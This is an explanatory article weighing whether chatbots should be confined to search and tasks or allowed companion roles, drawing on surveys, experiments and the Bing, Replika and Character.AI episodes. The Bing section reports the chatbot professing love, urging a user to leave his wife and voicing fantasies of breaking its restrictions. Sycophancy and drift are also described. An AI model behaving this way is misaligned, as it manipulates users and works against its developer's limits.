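# Should AI chatbots be limited to search and tasks, or allowed personal and social roles?

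## How chatbots come to have task roles or personal roles

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. People use chatbots to look things up, write and program. Some also confide in them, befriend them or treat them as romantic partners. Companies, researchers and legislators disagree about whether chatbots should take on these personal roles. Some would limit them to answering questions and carrying out tasks. Others say that people, or at least adults, should be free to talk to a chatbot about whatever they like, and that many benefit from doing so.

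How a chatbot responds to a personal problem depends on choices its makers made long before the conversation. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the time of the last train home, then for help structuring an essay, and then types that her boyfriend has left her and she cannot stop crying. The chatbot might give her a helpline number and return to the essay, offer some sympathy and practical advice, or keep her company late into the night and ask the next day how she slept. Such situations are ordinary. For example, Liam, a teenager in the BBC article *He calls me sweetheart and winks at me*, turned to Grok, a general assistant that competes with ChatGPT, for advice during a break-up.

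Chatbots differ in how far they allow personal and social roles. A task-limited chatbot answers only within a set purpose, such as search or customer service. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, will respond on almost any subject. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is designed and marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. Personal use means using any chatbot for emotional support, companionship or intimate conversation, whatever the company sold it for.

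General-purpose and companion chatbots are often the same technology with different instructions. For *A Life of Its Own* (2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants for everyday tasks. Both groups used the same mechanisms to store memories, wake the model on a timer while the user was away, and send unprompted messages, but their developers configured these mechanisms for different purposes. The researchers did not run the programs, and their comparison is direct evidence only for open-source chatbots because commercial companies keep their code closed.

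### What gives a chatbot its role

Developers build a chatbot's role in layers. They could restrict the role at any layer, but a restriction holds much more firmly at some layers than at others.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model books, websites and other text, has it predict each next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to the real text. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue a timetable, a school essay or a love letter, because its training text contained all of these, but it has no settled role yet. A developer could restrict the model at this stage by leaving out some material, most obviously sexual content. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study that Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science prepared after state legislators proposed two chatbot bills, notes that popular training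 datasets contain large quantities of sexually explicit and abusive text. Expressions of comfort and affection are harder to remove because they appear throughout novels, letters and forum posts, and a model trained without them would probably handle ordinary language badly.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers train the model on example conversations, then collect judgments about which of its answers are better and train it toward those. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers users, and gives it much of its persona, the character a chatbot presents. According to JCOTS, developers across the industry prioritise this "character" training because it makes a model more appealing, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes cultivating a "warm relationship" with users but doesn't want them to see more in it than there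 is. Fine-tuning can also produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, because people often rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. A developer who wanted a narrower chatbot could reward the model for declining romantic role-play, or for directing a distressed user to friends and professionals. This makes the behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model still generates every reply by probability.

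The company that runs the product, which may not be the one that trained the model, then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A railway company might instruct the chatbot to answer questions about trains and tickets and decline everything else. A companion service could give the same model a woman's name, a childhood in Lisbon and an instruction to be affectionate. Rewriting the prompt takes minutes and no training, so it is the easiest way to narrow or widen a role. But limits set this way are weak, because the model receives the prompt as text and a persistent user can add text that works against it. Developers who need a firm topic limit therefore usually add controls outside the prompt. Feng and colleagues found that, in both companions and assistants, whether a limit held depended on whether code or a prompt enforced it.

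Memory is information from earlier conversations that a chatbot stores and uses later. Usually, the software around the model saves notes and gives it the relevant ones when the user returns, while the model itself stays the same. The chatbot can then ask on Thursday about a break-up the user described on Tuesday. In the code that Feng and colleagues read, assistants used memory to resume unfinished tasks, while companions more often stored the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship. A company could restrict memory by storing a preference for short paragraphs but not details of a break-up, by deleting notes after a set time, or by letting users read and erase them.

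The rest of the product includes filters that check messages on their way in or out, limits on session length, notifications, a voice and an avatar. Some of these are part of human-like design, meaning features that make a chatbot seem like a person, such as a name, stated feelings or a lasting character. Voice appears to matter a good deal. In the ChatGPT histories that *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses, ChatGPT acted as a companion in 35.2% of the turns in audio conversations, far more than in typed ones. Speech may invite intimacy, as the researchers suggest, but people who already want company may also prefer to talk aloud. Restrictions in this part of the product can be the firmest, because ordinary code can enforce them whatever the model writes, as it does with a session limit. Companies can also apply a restriction only to minors if they have some form of age assurance, which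 is any method of finding out whether a user is an adult, from document checks to estimates based on behaviour.

Users then add their own instructions. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had turned general-purpose models into companions using external memory files, scheduled wake-ups and other tools. Nine described the result as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience when they started. The women were chosen because they had done this, so the interviews show that it is possible but not how common it is. Many users never make such a decision. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that Anthropic noticed long counselling or coaching conversations with Claude occasionally "morph into companionship", even though the user had come for something else. This drift is one reason JCOTS concludes that law cannot usefully separate companion chatbots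 from other chatbots.

### How much personal use there is

Estimates of personal use run from less than 1% to more than 90%, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Ten per cent said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who use them to search for information. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, so among those who do, the figures for emotional support and companionship double to 20% and 8%. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support at twice the national rate (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). JCOTS cites the Pew survey for a figure of 14% of adults, apparently by adding the 10% and 4%. That sum counts people who use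 chatbots for both purposes twice, so the true share who use them for either is between 10% and 14%.

British figures look much higher. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, draws on a census-representative survey of 2,028 people, 33% of whom had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The institute counted social interaction as well as support and companionship, which may explain much of the difference from Pew's result. Enock and Margetts report a similar figure, 31%, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, but theirs is a share of regular LLM users, so it excludes people who seldom or never use a chatbot.

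By JCOTS's reading of the institute's survey data, only 5% of respondents who used AI for emotional support used chatbots marketed for companionship. Pew's figures for individual brands are consistent with this, with 44% of American adults using ChatGPT and 3% using Character.ai, a service where users talk to invented characters.

Teenagers show the same preference. McStay's *Intimate Functionality* (2026) describes a survey that he and Vian Bakir ran at Bangor University. Of the 1,279 British teenagers they screened, all but 270 (about 79%) had used an AI companion. But the "companion" that these users named most was ChatGPT, at 78%. Their most common reason was getting advice, and romance and sex came last at around 5%. So the 79% includes a lot of use that an adult might just call asking a question. Whether teenagers confide in an AI is a better measure of intimacy. Bangor University's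 *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) says that 52% of the 1,009 users aged 13 to 18 who completed the survey had confided something important or serious to an AI at least once. The share who had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year was lower, at 25%, in Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, which covers nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales.

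People also use AI companions for tasks. When Common Sense Media asked American teenagers how they used them, the most common answer was "as a general tool" (46%), ahead of emotional or mental health support (12%), friendship (9%) and romance (8%), according to Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion?* (2025).

Companies can count conversations instead of asking people, and they find much smaller shares of personal use. Anthropic looked for what it calls affective conversations, personal exchanges in which people turn to Claude out of emotional or psychological need, including for relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and sexual role-play. Its main sample was 4,459,238 conversations drawn at random from the Free and Pro versions of Claude in April 2025. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% were affective, and that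 companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT had similar results. United Nations University's summary of it, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, reports that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games or role-play.

These results are compatible with the surveys. Imagine a hundred people who each send a hundred messages a month. Twenty of them write about their feelings, in ten messages each. A survey would report that 20% of users seek emotional support, which is Pew's figure. A company counting messages would find 200 personal ones out of 10,000, or 2%, which is roughly OpenAI's figure. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) calculates the mix of topics for each user and then averages across users, so that heavy users count no more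 than light ones. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) counts everyone who has had even one personal conversation and reaches 92.9%, but its sample is people who volunteered their chat histories, who may be far from typical.

The measured share of personal use also depends on how a study defines it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of use in a broader category, "expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that a later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations found that about 6% asked for personal advice. That 6% includes advice on careers and money, though, and relationships made up 12% of the advice, or about 0.7% of all conversations.

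Message shares are fairly good evidence that people use general-purpose chatbots mostly for tasks, but they are a poor measure of how many people a restriction would affect. Even 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is about 48 million messages a day, and that share could come from many people who each mention a bad week or from far fewer who talk to a chatbot every night.

### Three questions about restriction

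Whether to limit chatbots to search and tasks or allow them personal and social roles depends on three questions. Companies, researchers and legislatures have produced substantial evidence on each since 2023.

When a chatbot can take any role, a student who asks it for a train time may go on to use it for comfort. Some users become emotionally dependent, meaning they rely on a chatbot for emotional needs so much that they are distressed without it or other parts of their lives suffer. When Character.ai went offline for a time one June day, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than thirty times the usual hourly number, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and many of the posters described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. The case for restriction is strongest if the makers of a flexible chatbot cannot tell in advance which conversations will lead to dependence.

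The teenagers in the Bangor University survey valued a listener who was there at any hour and would not criticise them, and two thirds saw no effect on their human friendships. If most personal use is of this kind, a company or law that removes personal roles takes that listener away from many people to protect a few, and some of those who lose it may have nobody else to talk to.

Can one system safely serve both purposes? The student needs the right platform for her train, a frank opinion of her essay and some kindness about her break-up. If training a model to be kind also makes it less accurate or less frank, there is reason to build separate systems for tasks and for company. The case for separating them is much weaker if a single model can be gentle about the break-up and still tell her that the essay's argument fails.

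## The proposal that chatbots should behave like search engines, and Microsoft's Bing in 2023

The simplest way to keep chatbots out of personal roles is to make them behave like search engines. A search engine returns information and has no name, mood or apparent interest in the user. If the student whose boyfriend had left her wrote about it to such a chatbot, it would give her some articles on break-ups and a helpline number without expressing sympathy.

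Dave Winer, a veteran software developer, made roughly this proposal in 2025, after a report about a teenager's suicide that had led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios' *AI's mental health fix* quotes him as saying that a chatbot "should engage like a computer not a human". He argued that chatbots have no minds and cannot think. Axios points out that Google's search page answered questions for decades without posing as a person, and even its AI-written summaries avoid the first person. Chatbots that say "I" and greet people by name do so because their designers chose to make them behave that way.

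Winer's post is only a few sentences long. Other critics have made fuller arguments, and they disagree about how far chatbots should be restricted. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has criticised human-like machines since the 1990s, wants computers to be "supertools" rather than teammates. In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology before ChatGPT existed, the model of good design is a screen where people see the objects, choose an action and watch the result, as when they drop a file into the trash. In a 2023 article for The Atlantic, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for a legal ban on making programs that can pass for real people online, which he called "counterfeit people".

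*Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, proposes limits on human-like avatars, first-person pronouns, emojis and other expressions of emotion. Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, makes the mildest proposal in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, which asks for "personality without personhood". He accepts AI companions but wants developers to leave out claims of feeling, suffering or a wish for independence. His essay therefore supports restricting some human-like design, but not limiting chatbots to being tools.

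### The arguments for an impersonal chatbot

Human-like design can deceive people in two ways. A user may mistake a chatbot for a real person, as Dennett feared, or may know that it is software and still come to believe that it has a mind. Telling users that they are talking to a bot deals with the first problem, and a California law that took effect in 2019 requires this of bots used in sales and political campaigns. Public Citizen argues that such disclosure cannot deal with the second. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022, knew what kind of program he was talking to and still announced that it was sentient. Suleyman expects such beliefs to spread as chatbots gain better memories and more consistent preferences. He argues that claims of chatbot suffering will be very hard to rebut because nobody can observe consciousness directly. A shorter version of his essay, *The conscious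 AI is coming* (The Japan Times, 2025), predicts campaigns for AI rights and even citizenship.

It is less clear how many ordinary users hold such beliefs. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. They told participants that it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to pose as human. Even so, almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or otherwise, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether it understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). Many who rated it as conscious may have meant something closer to "attentive".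 The scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Axios also quotes, thinks users are less naive than critics fear, because people enjoy playing games with language.

Dependence is a separate worry, because a person can rely on a chatbot without any false belief about it. A chatbot that seems affectionate gives lonely people a reason to return, and the company may earn more when they do. Public Citizen describes CarynAI, a $1-a-minute chatbot in the likeness of a social media influencer, who said some fans had spent thousands of dollars within days. Lonely people are also more inclined to see human qualities in machines, so affectionate design may work best on those who have the least other company. This is a strong reason to distrust companies that charge by the minute, but it gives less reason to expect a plain style to prevent dependence, because some of what attracts people has little to do with style.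 Teenagers in the Bangor University survey valued chatbots' constant availability and lack of criticism, which an impersonal chatbot would still offer.

An open-ended role is also hard to test before release. A railway company can write down what its chatbot should answer and check a good sample of the likely questions. There is no such list for a chatbot that acts as a friend, and problems may appear only after weeks of conversation. If a user could reply in ten meaningfully different ways at each turn, a conversation of four turns could go 10,000 ways, but one of forty turns could go 10<sup>40</sup> ways, and a company could test almost none of them. Public Citizen wants strict safety tests before anyone deploys a system that imitates a social relationship, but some of the effects may take months to appear, and a company can hardly test for those without letting some people form such a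 relationship with the chatbot.

This is probably the best argument for the search model, but it supports only part of that model. People can ask a search engine about anything, so a search chatbot has to handle as many subjects as a companion does. Ordinary search is easier to test because each query more or less stands alone. A chatbot that carries a conversation forward loses that advantage, even if its maker calls it a search product.

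Shneiderman's main concern is responsibility. His essay argues that people must be able to anticipate what a tool will do because they, not the machine, are responsible for the outcome. Human-like presentation can obscure that responsibility. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns in Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* that people who treat robots as teammates develop false expectations of what the robots can be responsible for. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises a similar concern about the language of AI policy, and Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* urges scientists and journalists to rephrase their descriptions of AI even if the result feels awkward.

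Less human-like wording may achieve little. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave people descriptions of language models or recommendation systems, some in human-like terms and some in plain ones, and compared how far their opinions moved. It found no meaningful difference, although most of the results for language models were inconclusive. The experiment tested descriptions of AI, so a chatbot's own use of "I" could still matter. A court or legislature can hold a company responsible for its product whatever pronoun the product uses, so concern about responsibility is a reason for clear law more than for a particular style of speech.

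### ELIZA and the attachment to simple machines

The main objection to restricting chatbots to search and tasks is that people become attached even to machines with almost no persona. The usual example is ELIZA, the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in a 1966 paper.

ELIZA followed a script of keywords and rules for each, rather than learning from text as a language model does. When a user typed a sentence, the program searched it for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. A rule for that keyword split the sentence into parts and put some of them into a ready-made reply, after exchanging words such as "my" and "your". The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. This suited the program well because such a therapist can keep a conversation going without knowing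 anything about the world.

Suppose a user typed "My boyfriend ignores me". The program could find the keyword "my", turn the sentence into "your boyfriend ignores you" and ask "Why do you say your boyfriend ignores you?" If she then typed "Christmas made it worse" and the script had no rule for those words, the program would reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". It could also store her first sentence and later ask "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend ignores you?" A user in distress might easily mistake this for insight, although the program had only copied her words into another template.

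According to Axios, people started confiding in ELIZA immediately, which dismayed Weizenbaum. In a passage quoted by Public Citizen, he wrote that very short contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His observation doesn't show how many users reacted this way or for how long. Later researchers named the tendency the ELIZA effect, and similar reactions occur with even less language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move about a screen and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. *The ChatGPT choice* (Eisikovits, 2023) mentions elderly people in Japan who grow attached to care robots that neither look nor talk like people, sometimes seeing them as their own children. Conversation also brings its own habits. *Chatbots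 and Human Conversation* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how its two writers found themselves typing "please" to ChatGPT, a word they had never used with a computer before.

Advocates of restriction can fairly reply that ELIZA, though technically simple, had a persona. It had a woman's name, played a therapist and habitually asked about people's lives. Weizenbaum's users were reacting to a simple machine in a very personal role, not to a machine with no role. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever also argue that the sense of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with modern language models. Freire and colleagues reply that modern models can falter in long conversations too, and that better performance may simply strengthen the illusion. Either way, ELIZA is evidence that removing human-like traits won't eliminate attachment, but not evidence of how much attachment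 those traits add.

### Removing human-like traits from a chatbot's answers

Public Citizen lists traits that a company could remove from a chatbot, including first-person pronouns, hesitations such as "um", realistic voices, personal opinions and anecdotes. Some critics would start with the word "I". The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* argues that a language model should not pretend to be an "I", and suggests that companies keep the word because it is seductive.

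*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collected 700 exchanges with chatbots and had 350 people in the United States rewrite the answers to seem less human. In about 80% of the examples, at least one participant found signs of human-likeness. Participants removed much more than pronouns, including "I think", apologies, compliments, offers of help and claims of physical experience. The researchers sorted the edits into 28 kinds. One participant replaced a chatbot's remark that it had never seen a homeless person with the statement that AI tools do not inhabit the physical world. Changes like these remove a falsehood, and users lose very little.

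Other edits removed useful content. Participants deleted advice, background that the user had not asked for, knowledge of culture and politics, and expressions of doubt, because all of these suggested a mind at work. One participant changed a hesitant guess at some dog breeds into a flat statement that the breeds were popular pets. The new version sounds more like a machine, but the user can no longer tell that the chatbot was guessing. Some participants thought that replying to the user at all was human-like, though they accepted that a chatbot has to do it. Edits could also fail to remove a human-like claim. When a chatbot claimed to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012, a participant changed this to "a young AI", which still implies that the software was once young.

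Removing expressions of doubt is a particular problem for the search model, because an impersonal answer can sound more authoritative than it deserves. Public Citizen cites researchers who warned in the journal Science that chatbots give false or biased answers in a confident tone, and who found this especially troubling in search engines. A company that removed every "I'm not sure" to keep users from trusting a chatbot as they would a person could make them more likely to believe its wrong answers.

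Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues collected these edits without measuring their effect on readers, and only five of the eleven earlier papers that had proposed such changes had tested whether they worked. A separate study tried removal on a working model. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, began by devising a score for human-like tone. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable a text is when "He said" or "She said" comes before it, and how probable it is after "It said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

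*T(s)* = log { [*P*(He said *s*) + *P*(She said *s*)] / *P*(It said *s*) }

Here *s* is the text and *P* is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the whole phrase. A score above zero means the text is more typical of a person. "Hello!" scores above zero, and a line of computer code scores below zero.

The researchers applied the score to more than 400,000 examples, mostly from collections in which people had chosen between two chatbot answers. People tended to choose the less human-like one. The preference was consistent but slight, and the largest difference in any collection was about 4%. For greetings, there was a 3% difference in favor of the more human-like answer, but it was not statistically significant. Human-like answers also tended to score high on a related measure of social closeness (a correlation of 0.87), which fits the worry that they invite attachment. But both scores were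 calculated with GPT-2 using similar phrases, such as "She said" and "My friend said", so the method may explain some of the correlation.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky then fine-tuned a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-like one. The new model sounded less human and scored higher than the original on the difficult chat, reasoning and safety parts of a standard benchmark, but lower on ordinary chat. The change of tone probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because a comparison model they trained on pairs chosen at random rather than by tone performed about as well overall. Also, in one of the benchmark's mathematics tests, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model can score higher there by avoiding the word.

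People who compared the two models' answers to 500 prompts preferred the less human-like model for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who liked the new answers called them "less wordy", and one objected to software saying sorry when it cannot feel anything. Those who liked the old answers called them "personable" and "engaging". For everyday requests, a developer can apparently remove a lot of friendliness without making users less satisfied on average. The study provides little evidence about people in distress, because its examples came from general-purpose use. The researchers acknowledge that people prefer more empathetic language when they want emotional support, so a student who doesn't miss the pleasantries when getting help with an essay may still miss them when upset.

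Removing humanlike features may also do less than its advocates hope. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of a chatbot. The plainest had a robot emoji, replied at a steady speed and kept to facts. The most humanlike had a name such as Alex, used emojis and slang, varied its speed, expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. On average, people rated the second version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, a real but modest effect for such a thorough redesign. Ratings of the chatbot's consciousness did not differ significantly. If the danger is that people believe chatbots are conscious, as Suleyman argues, removing a name and a warm manner may not reduce it much.

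The effect also varied by country. People in Brazil, Germany and the United States found the most human-like version clearly more human, but people in Egypt, India and Japan did not, and it did not raise trust everywhere. The researchers conclude that governments should not assume the risk is the same in every country. But each participant had only one conversation, about harmless subjects, so the experiment cannot rule out that a warm persona makes people more dependent over several months.

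### Bing's long conversations

In 2023 Microsoft unintentionally ran something like a trial of restricting a chatbot to search. It had added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Although the product had the purpose that advocates of restriction recommend, its long conversations turned personal.

In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours talking to an early version of Bing's chatbot, also known as Sydney. It wrote that it loved him and told him to leave his wife. It also described "fantasies" of breaking the restrictions Microsoft had set and of spreading misinformation, as Eisikovits recounts. Roose knew the chatbot had no mind, but he still came away "deeply unsettled, even frightened", in words that Public Citizen quotes. That knowledge did not protect him from the chatbot's emotional effect, as critics of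 simple disclosure would predict.

When Roose asked Microsoft about the conversation, the company said that he had used the chatbot for too long and that it had designed the technology for shorter interactions. This is plausible, because a language model receives the earlier conversation along with each new message. An emotional passage becomes part of the text the model continues, and one strange reply makes another more likely. Researchers have since measured such drift in a chatbot's persona. But the explanation also supports the argument about testing, because Microsoft had released a product that allowed longer conversations than it was ready for. It also shows how responsibility can become unclear, since Microsoft attributed the problem to the customer's behaviour when the company could have ended the session itself.

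Some observers drew the opposite conclusion to Winer's. AI as Normal Technology's *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why* suggested that users could avoid Bing's aggressive replies by thinking of it as a person and steering away from subjects that might provoke it. Dennett himself had long argued, as Freire and colleagues note, that people can best predict some systems by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. On this view, describing a chatbot in human terms can help users predict what it will do, which is what Shneiderman wants from a tool. But advice to treat a search engine as a person is odd, and a user who needs it has reason to want a more predictable product.

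Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations and reducing the chatbot's tendency to express emotion. The length limit made Bing more like ordinary search, where each query starts afresh. A firm limit prevents a two-hour conversation like Roose's, because the user has to start over before a mood can build up, and it leaves the company fewer possible conversations to test. It cannot stop someone from confiding in the first message or starting a new conversation every night. Because Microsoft changed both the length and the tone, we can't tell from this episode which change had more effect.

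The restrictions also had drawbacks. Some users complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the chatbot, according to Public Citizen. Limiting conversation length to control what people talk about also affects people who want nothing personal from a chatbot. Someone comparing mortgages, or a student working through an essay paragraph by paragraph, may need many turns and has to explain the task again when the limit ends the conversation.

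Microsoft later relaxed its control of Bing's tone and let users choose between "creative", "balanced" and "precise" personalities, so they could again have a livelier chatbot or pick something closer to a search engine. The complaints probably contributed to the change, and so did competition, since Microsoft's rivals had no duty to make their chatbots equally dull. Public Citizen sees this as a general problem with voluntary restraint, because engaging chatbots attract users and some companies will compete by making theirs more emotional. Google seemed to be taking a more cautious approach in its own conversational search page, which avoided the word "I". But Google had also released Bard, a separate chatbot, so people who used the impersonal search page could still go to Bard for a conversation.

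## Replika and Character.AI, two companion services that withdrew personal functions

Most people used Bing to search, so Microsoft's limits did little more than inconvenience them. Replika and Character.AI had built their businesses on companionship, and when they withdrew part of it, many users lost what they had come for. In February 2023 Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play, for everyone at once and without warning, a change that affected mainly adults. In November 2025 Character.AI ended open-ended conversation for users under 18, after four weeks' notice. Both changes are natural experiments of a kind, because each happened on a known date and researchers can compare what users did before and after.

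### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika's American maker, Luka, advertises it as "The AI companion who cares". Basic conversation was free. A subscription of $19.99 a month let users choose a relationship, such as friend, partner or spouse, and engage in sexual role-play. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

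On 2 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in its app, Replika. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It strengthened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, including adults. Chatbots that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of "sexual rejection" and "heartbreak", and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

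Seven weeks later, on 24 March, Luka let users return to the old version, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and announced the decision in May. Garante privacy's *AI*, the authority's notice, lists the violations. Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age check at registration or afterwards, although it said that it excluded minors. An appeal was pending when the authority published the notice. None of the violations concerns whether an adult may have a romantic chatbot. Luka had removed a function for adults in response to a complaint about children, and two years later the authority still found Luka's new age checks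 deficient.

### Users' grief after the update

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used language models to identify the emotion in each post and whether the post was positive, negative or neutral, and searched for phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone".

| Posts in Replika forums | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
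|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose from about a quarter of the total to 38%. To check for a seasonal pattern, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022, when the negative share fell by about one percentage point. The contrast between the two years had a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data) of 1.84, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But because the calculation compares days rather than people, it measures how sharply the mood of the forums changed, not how much worse the typical user felt. There was no such rise after another Replika update in June 2023.

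The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had classified as sad. In 60 of them, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 of those 60, they described losing it altogether. Some users were therefore grieving in a fairly ordinary sense. Many others were angry customers, and posts about refunds outnumbered posts with mental health terms by five to one. Users who post in a fan forum are also likely to be among the most attached, and they read each other's posts, so distress can spread there.

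*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the fivefold rise in the share of mental health posts as causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues say that the Reddit data cannot establish a cause. Still, the timing and the comparison with 2022 suggest that the update was probably the cause, though 63 posts are a weak basis for estimating how many people it harmed.

To test causation, the researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Some imagined that their companion acted the same after an update, and others that it became cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Mourning averaged 8 on a 100-point scale in the first group and 51 in the second. When the company in the story also let users go back to the old version, mourning over the cold companion fell to 39 (*d* = 0.44), so most of the effect remained. The researchers attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity",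 the sense that the original companion has gone even though something with the same name still answers.

An improvement can have the same effect. In a further experiment, the researchers divided 302 users into three groups and asked one group to imagine a more capable companion that was in love with over 600 other people. That group rated the new companion as technically better than the old one, yet their mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 in a group whose companion had not changed. These updates were imagined, and people are often poor judges of how they would feel. Still, the results fit what happened on Reddit and suggest that a company can hurt its users without restricting anything.

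In a survey of 101 Replika users, Replika scored higher than close friends for closeness, support and satisfaction, and only close family members scored higher than Replika. In another survey, 120 users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app or car but less than a pet. Both groups came from Replika's online communities, so the results are weak evidence about casual users.

Signs of dependence appeared well before the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarises an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, in which users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. Opponents of restriction can cite the grief of 2023 as evidence that removing a personal role hurts people. Supporters can answer that nobody would have grieved if Luka had not first sold them a partner that it could alter overnight. That is a good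 argument for keeping new users out of such relationships, but a poor one for ending existing ones. Luka's final arrangement, which restored the old version only to existing users, roughly matches this distinction.

### Users who say that Replika helped them

People often start using Replika at a bad time in their lives. Of 59 users in *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 started because they were lonely, including one who was alone in a hospital. Others wanted help with panic attacks or depression.

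The best-known evidence of benefit is a late 2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, reported in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). On a standard scale, 90% of them were lonely. Half (501) described Replika as a friend or companion that was always available, did not judge them or was good to talk to. About 18% described something like therapy, and 24% reported changes in their lives, such as handling stress better in a relationship. Thirty participants (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One participant said that Replika was "almost certainly" solely responsible for preventing an attempt on at least one occasion.

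Among the other 976 students in the survey, 23% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced those relationships, and 69% did not say. Few students complained, though one felt dependent on Replika for their mental health and two were uncomfortable with its sexual conversations.

A survey like this can show that some people experience a chatbot as a lifeline, and what they value in it. Users are the best source for that, but a much worse one for what would have happened without the chatbot. A student who survived a crisis while talking to Replika may credit it with something that time, a friend or medication would also have done. Because the researchers recruited only people who had used the app for at least a month, they would have missed anyone who left because it had made things worse, and anyone who had died. The count of thirty could also be too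 low, since the students who mentioned suicide did so unprompted and others may have kept quiet. Randomised trials can deal with some of these problems for loneliness, but suicide attempts are too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect an effect.

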